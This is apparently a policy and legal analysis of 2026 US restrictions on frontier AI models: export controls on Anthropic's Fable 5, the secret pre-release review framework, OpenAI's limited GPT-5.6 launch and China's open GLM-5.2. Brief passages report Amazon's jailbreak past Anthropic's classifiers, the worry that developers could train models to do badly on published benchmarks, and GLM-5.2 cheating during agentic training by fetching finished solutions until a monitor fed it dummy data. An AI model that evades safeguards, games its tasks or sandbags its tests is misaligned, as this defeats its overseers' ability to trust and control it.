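Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which covers the risk that an item will reach a hostile country's military intelligence service.

Section 4817 allows is-informed letters as a form of interim control, but only for technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies, according to the full text on the legal website FindLaw. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether export controls would slow its spread, and they must give the public a chance to comment.

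On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether open-weight models had the same abilities as Fable 5. The public cannot have commented on Fable 5 itself, which was three days old when the order came, so the government would have to show that it had previously identified a broader category that included the model. It could also argue that interim controls are useless if they must wait for a long consultation. That argument is sensible for emergencies, but it fits the section's wording badly.

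The military-intelligence rule has no such requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and applies to a few other countries, including Iran and North Korea. It covers the intelligence branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

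Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for fearing diversion. Diversion can also happen through a third country, so BIS can reasonably restrict sales to a trader in a friendly country who supplies the Russian army. But the rule covers "specific exports", and Lutnick applied it to every foreign user, without distinguishing a suspected front company from a Canadian law firm. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented.

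The government could reply that a Russian officer might use an account registered in Canada, and Anthropic would have no reliable way of knowing. This is a good reason to look beyond the named countries, but it does not explain why the order covered only foreign nationals, since the same officer could have used an account registered to an American.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Both powers depend on Anthropic having exported something that the regulations cover. The weights are the easiest case, because they are a file that someone could copy and send abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But customers who use Claude through an app or an API never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its customers.

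Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, well before today's AI chatbots existed.

A more basic problem is that Lutnick did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. Information counts as technology because someone requires it for one of those purposes. The design of a machine tool, for example, qualifies because a factory needs it to build the tool.

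### Whether an API request is an export

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that letting foreigners use a computer service was not in itself an export. It issued the first of three advisory opinions in January 2009, after a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS replied that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do in June 2026.

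In January 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a cloud provider did not need a deemed-export licence to employ foreign IT administrators, according to the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). In its third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), BIS found that letting customers run a provider's software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government. DeButts (2014) concluded that online software companies could now serve customers abroad without a licence.

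These opinions help Anthropic's side a great deal, but they don't settle the matter. BIS wrote each one for a particular company and its facts. In the 2009 case, customers brought their own data and the provider could not see what programs they ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the capability that worried officials. The 2014 case is closer to Claude, but BIS also wrote in that opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", which a government lawyer would quote.

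For foreigners inside the United States, the government also has to show a "release". Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, this means letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with them in speech or writing. A Claude user types a question and reads an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release.

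The essay predicts that the government will rely on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, do this with Claude. If a rival can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access to the model might be as good as a copy. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat API access as a release because it allows slow, imperfect copying, when object code also allows such copying and is excluded. Distillation also usually produces a weaker model than the original, so API access is a poor comparison to handing over the weights.

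In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of technology subject to the export regulations. The bill was still pending on June 30. The House vote suggests that BIS does not already have this power, although lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote does not decide what an existing law means.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes the difficulty of controlling API access to export rules that deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item. An API runs continuously, and one customer may send it thousands of requests an hour, so nobody can license each answer from Claude the way officials can inspect a shipment of chips before it leaves.

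### The best case for the order

The government has a better argument if it focuses on Claude's answers. Sending text to someone abroad is plainly a transmission, and if the text contains controlled technology, the sender needs a licence. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool could count as technology whether a person or a model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that regulators have neglected model outputs while focusing on chips and weights.

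Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "at least facially plausible" because Amazon had found a way past Anthropic's classifiers, and neither Anthropic nor the government could know which foreign user would try it next. On this view, banning all foreign access was a precaution against exports that nobody could identify in advance.

The argument depends heavily on how dangerous the answers were. If Amazon's jailbreak produced only what Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.7 could produce, it can hardly justify cutting off every foreign user. The government would also have to identify the controlled items that the answers helped people build or use. Lutnick's letter did not establish how dangerous the answers were or identify any such items, because it restricted the models rather than a category of answers.

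The order banned the use of a model worldwide, which probably went beyond what the law allowed. BIS could have defended a narrower order much more easily, such as one that restricted transfers of the weights or required Anthropic to stop giving foreigners specified kinds of exploit code. Still, a company that receives such a letter has to obey it or risk prosecution while the courts decide.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

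Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has some staff in Canada, filed case No. 1:26-cv-02225 in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform". According to TechSpot, the company told the court that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. That is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been on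 sale for only a few days and Opus 4.8 was still available.

Legion's legal arguments were better. One was that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category Congress protected from sanctions so that Americans can exchange books, films and news with other countries. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export regulations as lacking this protection. However, section 4817 has a mandatory exception for anything the sanctions law protects in this way. If a court accepted that Claude's answers were informational materials, Lutnick could not have used his emerging-technology power against them.

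Press and law-firm accounts of the case do not report a ruling. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for a judge to cancel. Courts usually dismiss such a case unless the plaintiff can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again. Lutnick said he lifted the controls because the risk of diversion had fallen, and he did not concede that he had lacked the power to impose them. The dispute therefore seems paused rather than resolved, as the title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) suggests.

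Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, it could keep a restricted model running for Americans and cut off only foreigners. Foreign customers therefore have more reason than American ones to want a model they can run themselves.

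### Why published weights are different

The export regulations generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* applies this exclusion to material available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including files on a public website. An American developer that posts its weights for anyone to download and share therefore has a strong argument that BIS can no longer control them. Anthropic could not easily have made the same argument for Fable 5, because it sold the public access to the model but kept the weights secret.

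The abandoned AI diffusion rule of January 2025 made the same distinction. It exempted published weights, but its controls on closed models would have covered even those that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. Well before anyone lost access to Fable 5, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the exemption would encourage countries with limited access to American technology to turn to open models, and that China would benefit as the main supplier of those models.

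BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material, and has done so before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the regulations, as are files that a machine can use directly to make certain gun parts. The government could write a similar exception for the weights of models with strong hacking capabilities. It would face free-speech objections, and it would need to act before the weights were released.

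Export law was even harder to apply to Kimi K2.7, because its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company, and an American who downloads the model is importing it. Even if BIS found a legal basis for an order, Moonshot could not retrieve the copies on other people's machines, which keep working without an internet connection.

The protection applies to the published file and may not extend to new versions a company makes from it. If an American company trains a downloaded model further on its own data and keeps the new weights private, the new version is unpublished, and BIS could in principle require a licence to send it abroad.

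### What the government could still restrict

The US government has other ways to make open models harder to use, and some would work better against Chinese models than they would have against Fable 5.

| Legal tool | Whom it could affect | Main weakness against open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on technology from foreign adversaries | US companies that host, sell or use a Chinese model | Private copies are hard to find, and weights may count as informational materials |
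| Treasury sanctions | US companies and people that deal with a named developer | A user can download a free model without paying the developer |
| Limits on services by US persons | US hosts and engineers that help foreign military intelligence | Ordinary customers are unaffected |
| New export controls on weights | US developers that have not yet published a model | Weights that are already public stay public |
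| Export controls on chips | Chinese developers that want to train new models | Existing models still work |

The rules on foreign technology come from Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries' threats to American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls them a poor basis for the Fable 5 order because they target imports. A Chinese model on an American server is much closer to what they cover. The essay adds that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already reach some cloud services, so the government would not need to call remote access an export to sanction a Chinese developer's API.

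The limits on services also apply without an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended them to Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services. An American host that knowingly ran Kimi K2.7 for the GRU could break this rule even though the weights are public. The rule addresses the danger Lutnick described far more directly than a ban on Canadian lawyers does.

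For American models, BIS could publish technical thresholds and apply them to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing temporary category for newly controlled items. Companies would then at least know in advance which models worried the government. Officials would also have to decide what to do about open releases. McGuire told Schneider that he did not see how officials could "possibly permit an open-source Mythos" if they applied the reasoning behind the Fable 5 order consistently.

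Hosts are the easiest target because they have offices, bank accounts and customers in the United States. A ban on hosting could disrupt the businesses that rent open models almost as suddenly as the June 12 order disrupted Anthropic's customers. Those businesses could move to a host in another country only if American law still let them use the model.

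## The limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review system

Officials asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most customers, and the company agreed. They did not use export law to limit the model. The request stemmed from President Trump's June 2 executive order, which called for a voluntary review system that officials were still designing in late June.

### Executive Order 14409

An earlier, stricter draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The White House pulled it on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models.

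The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the system. Section 3 begins with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. After consulting White House and cybersecurity officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on these tests to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its model is covered.

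There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on a published benchmark and attackers could learn from it. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can take three steps:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
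2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The government gets the model first, then the partners, then everyone else, and the order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last. A company could therefore follow the framework exactly and still wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

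Government testing was not new. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The third step was more unusual because it gave officials a say in choosing a company's first customers.

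The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It applies only to section 3, so it did not limit the Commerce Department's export powers, which Lutnick used ten days later. Section 5 adds that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

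Just Security noted that the order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without one. The think tank CSIS also thought the order was mild, concluding in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. According to PBS, the White House wrote on social media that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

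### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before June 12, and officials had already previewed the model's abilities, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

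OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on Wednesday, June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff about the limited preview the same day, according to The Information. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

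OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Altman confirmed this on X on launch day, June 26, calling it bad news that GPT-5.6 was starting in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners around the world. The company was complying because it believed doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

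About 20 organisations got access to GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. PYMNTS described them as American. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that they used the models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

It is less clear how much power officials had over the list. Altman's memo described government approval of each customer, while OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials had seen the names. OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a third version for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman's version is probably closest to what happened, because he was explaining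 the delay to his own employees and had little reason to exaggerate the government's role.

### Why the government was worried

GPT-5.6 came in three sizes: the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own figures support that comparison for Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens.

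OpenAI tested Sol's ability to attack Firefox and Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome browser. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. The company also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks so that it could fix them before release.

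The case for holding back Terra and Luna was weaker. OpenAI described Terra as half the price of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and competitive with it. All three models showed strong gains on another hacking test, ExploitGym, and officials may not have wanted to choose which models in the family to hold back. But if Terra was about as capable as GPT-5.5, holding it back protected very little.

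The limited launch may have helped open models by delaying cheaper OpenAI models, as well as by making customers fear losing access. Nobody lost a product they were using, because GPT-5.6 had never been on sale and GPT-5.5 stayed available, but most customers had to wait 13 days for a cheaper option. Terra cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Luna cost $1 and $6. A company comparing prices in late June, when several open models were competing on cost, could not yet buy the OpenAI models that competed best with them on price.

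### The release on July 9

CAISI ran more tests after the preview began, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered by Gizmodo.

On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Quartz (2026) also reported the approval. OpenAI announced the release date late Tuesday night, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. All three models came out on Thursday, July 9.

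A White House official disputed this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June 2 order and called any tests or meetings voluntary.

This is legally correct, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any order, but it is hard to accept as a description of what happened. OpenAI wanted an open launch and would have held it two weeks earlier if the timing had been entirely its decision. It publicly objected to the limit, waited while the government tested the model, and announced a date on the day Axios' source reported the green light.

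### A request and an order

Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI complied with a request, whereas Anthropic followed a legally binding order.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export-control letter from the Commerce Department | A request from two White House offices |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Legal penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
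| Effect on customers | Everyone lost both models | Most customers waited for a new model |
| What a court could review | The letter, which Legion LegalTech challenged | No formal decision |
| How it ended | Lutnick withdrew the letter | OpenAI announced a public launch |

Restricting a model before launch does much less damage than restricting it afterward, because customers have not built anything on it yet and the developer can plan around the delay. If officials are going to restrict a model, it is better to do so before launch than three days after they approved its release.

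The request was worse than Lutnick's letter in one respect, because it gave OpenAI's customers no stated legal basis to challenge. Lutnick's letter cited one, so lawyers, members of Congress and one customer could argue that he had exceeded it. A business that officials left off OpenAI's list of partners would not have known which rule it had failed to meet, or whether a rule existed.

The letter to Anthropic also made it riskier for OpenAI to refuse the government's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could force a model offline within hours. OpenAI was already talking to officials before then, so it may have cooperated anyway. But OpenAI said it complied because this offered the best chance of a broad launch within weeks, which suggests it expected more trouble if it refused.

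### The unpublished framework

The 60 days for designing the framework ended on August 1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. On August 4 officials went over the finished version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The White House decided to show the framework only to companies that took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June 2 order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that it does not make the framework secret. An official told reporters that the government was not going to broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified." In September, even the companies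 involved were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
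- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the government's 30 days, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The exclusion of open models goes beyond the June 2 order, which defines covered models by their hacking abilities and does not mention whether the weights are public. The exclusion is partly practical, since a Chinese developer would be unlikely to give the NSA a month of access to an unreleased model. But a closed American model may face a review that an equally capable open model avoids. Customers who worry about government delays therefore have a reason they lacked in the spring to prefer open models.

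The limits on employees could also hurt AI companies, because they use their newest models in their own research. Officials reduced the burden somewhat by encouraging companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

Smaller developers complained that companies with less advanced models were likely to be left out, and that those outside the meetings did not know the rules they might later have to meet. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor reported that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

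Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which products and customers to approve without oversight. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of documents, including the framework itself and records of its legal basis.

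On October 30 the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

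- **The framework:** seven pages, dated July 31.
- **A draft executive order on AI security:** seven pages, dated May 24. The government cited it as the record covering the framework's legal authority.
- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records dated June 25 to September 17, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption the government invoked applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or parts of it may repeat classified material. If the second record, a draft of the president's own order, is the administration's best evidence of legal authority, critics have more reason to doubt that any statute supports the system.

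### Licensing in practice

Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, had expected something like this. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Ball argued that the June 2 order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He thought the main problem was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime".

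Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August. Conner conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that the government now influenced the standards models had to meet, who got them early and when the public got them. Conner considered the framework "voluntary" in name only because the order to Anthropic served as an implicit threat to any developer that refused to cooperate.

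Conner was especially worried about favouritism. With a secret list, a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration's fight with Anthropic gives some reason to take them seriously.

In October Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare, asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The two articles are one person's view, but criticism has also come from outside the left. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute (2026), which had cautiously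 welcomed the order in June, objected in August that secret rules violated the rule of law.

Cato opposes licensing itself and thinks secrecy makes it worse, while Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On that view, an actual licensing law would be better than the current system because developers could read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

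The administration's reply relies on the word "voluntary" and the disclaimer in section 3. The administration can also point out that the system affects few models. The source who told Axios about GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability denied that the government was taking a stricter approach in general, and the framework reportedly leaves most developers alone.

Even a narrow system can work like licensing for the companies inside it. The strongest evidence is the government's list of withheld records, in which officials described trusted partners as "cleared" for access. The messages on the list began on June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, and continued for nearly seven weeks after the framework was finished. The White House denied granting permission for GPT-5.6's public launch, but officials were approving customers during the stage before a public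 launch.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and early July. The description is harder to apply to the months after that, because critics can show that officials kept clearing early customers, but not that anyone in government has delayed a public launch since GPT-5.6.

### Releases since the framework

OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). AI companies often release products in stages for commercial reasons, so the phasing alone does not show that the government asked for it. The last of the withheld messages about trusted partners dates from two weeks after the rollout began, but the published list omits the names of the models involved.

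Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presented this as the company's own choice. Customers waiting for a closed model can therefore face delays even when the government isn't involved.

The November launches looked much more ordinary. On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own vetting programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to paying ChatGPT users and through its API, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

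It is not publicly known whether officials reviewed these models before release, though they probably saw Fable 5.2, since Anthropic promised in June to give them early access. If a company lets officials test a model for 30 days before it announces a launch date, customers won't notice the wait. That would be an improvement on June, but it would also make the government's influence harder to see, because a company that changed or delayed a model during a confidential review would not have to tell customers why.

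## GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model released while Fable 5 was offline

On June 13, the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, which outside testers soon ranked as the best open-weight model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Because the model's release and the order to Anthropic came within days of each other, it is hard to tell how many users wanted protection from government restrictions rather than just a good, cheap model.

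### The launch and the weights

On Saturday, June 13, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan. On Tuesday, June 16, it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives both dates, and SemiAnalysis also dates the download page to June 16. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial site, dates the announcement to June 17; it was already Wednesday morning in China at the time.

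GLM-5.2 was not an open model for its first three days. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced it on X under the heading "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open", but The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) found no weights to download, no published test results and an error message in place of the official blog post. Subscribers depended on Z.ai for access, just as Anthropic's customers had depended on Anthropic for Fable 5.

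### Whether Z.ai was responding to the order

Z.ai used the order in its marketing. Tang began the post by expressing regret over "the sudden restriction of certain frontier models" and argued that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few people could revoke. Tang did not name Anthropic, but most readers would have recognized the reference.

Tang also set the opening for 5:21 and called it "this special moment". Lutnick's letter had reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern the day before, and The Context was sure Tang had chosen the time deliberately. That is probably right, although 521 is also Chinese internet slang for "I love you" and the model's version number is 5.2.

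Z.ai seems to have hurried the launch, since it released GLM-5.2 at a weekend and without the weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that companies usually have an odd reason for releasing a model at a weekend. He thought Z.ai wanted to exploit a different complaint, that Anthropic was hostile to open science because Fable 5 had silent safeguards affecting AI researchers. He believed Chinese developers had been taking "easy marketing wins like this" for a year or two.

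The order cannot have led Z.ai to build the model, though, because training takes far longer than a day. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the additional training for the next version, GLM-5.3, took a month, even though that version reused GLM-5.2's design. The company also released six versions in about 11 months, so another was due around then. Three outside groups had results for GLM-5.2 on long programming and research tests by June 16, which suggests they had access before the public did.

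Z.ai most likely had GLM-5.2 nearly ready and brought the launch forward by a few days. Without the order, the model would probably still have been available to customers in June, but with less publicity and with Fable 5 as a competitor. Any growth in its use therefore reflects both the arrival of a better open model and the absence of Fable 5.

Investors reacted quickly to GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42% during trading on June 22. The company's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was about $142 million, so investors were valuing it much more on future customers than on existing ones.

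### A very large model that uses 5% of its weights at a time

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights in a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into smaller networks, called experts, and a small component in each of these layers selects a few experts for each token. As a result, GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion weights, or 5.4% of the total, for any one token. Its design comes from an earlier model, GLM-5, which has 256 experts (GLM-5 Team, *GLM-5*, 2026).

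This means the model takes much less computing to run than a dense model of the same size, because the number of calculations per token depends mainly on the active weights. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts. Willison put the full download at 1.51 terabytes. Z.ai also offers a compressed version with one byte per weight instead of two. Some pages list the total as 753 billion weights, probably because they count an extra part that helps the model produce text faster.

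GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens at once, about 750,000 English words, compared with 200,000 tokens for GLM-5.1. Long inputs require a lot of computation because a standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one. GLM-5.2 uses a component called an indexer to select the most relevant earlier tokens. GLM-5 ran an indexer at every layer, while GLM-5.2 runs one at every fourth layer and reuses the selection for the next three. Z.ai reports that this reduces the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 for a million-token input.

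GLM-5.2 handles only text, so programmers can't show it screenshots. When Lambert used it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software tried to send it images, which broke the session, and Lambert had to clear the conversation before continuing. Lambert still found the model very easy to set up and thought it immediately "felt right" for the work.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses software tools. During this training, it learned to cheat more often than GLM-5.1 had, for example by fetching a finished solution from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, described how Z.ai used a filter to flag suspicious actions and a second language model to judge them. When GLM-5.2 tried a forbidden shortcut, the system fed it dummy data.

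### Did Z.ai train it on Huawei chips?

Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai had trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend chips and no NVIDIA hardware, and called this a "slap in the face" for US export controls. If true, training the models this way would be a considerable achievement. The article also cites an estimate that Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chip has about 60% of the performance of NVIDIA's H100 when running models.

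Z.ai's documents do not support the claim. The GLM-5 Team described adapting the model to Huawei's chips and six other Chinese platforms, but its account covers running the finished model, including compressing it to fit on a single Huawei server. Z.ai's interim results likewise link its cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips to inference, meaning running a model. They also describe GLM-5.3-Flash, from August, as the first model for which Z.ai handled very heavy traffic entirely on such a cluster.

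Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes the training claim to Reuters and says Z.ai had not confirmed it. Some journalists may have confused training on Chinese chips with running on them. Z.ai has not disclosed which hardware it used to train GLM-5.2. It could have used NVIDIA chips bought before the US restricted its purchases, or chips it rented. The model is therefore weak evidence that the chip controls have failed.

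### What the Entity List prevents

The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped China's military. Exporters need a licence to send Z.ai anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and the department normally refuses to grant one. This cuts the company off from legal direct purchases of NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

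The list restricts what Americans can send to Z.ai, but they can still download GLM-5.2, change it and sell access to it. The American hosts Fireworks, Baseten and DeepInfra offered it from the start. Even NVIDIA, which cannot sell Z.ai its best chips, offers the model worldwide and describes it as ready for commercial use.

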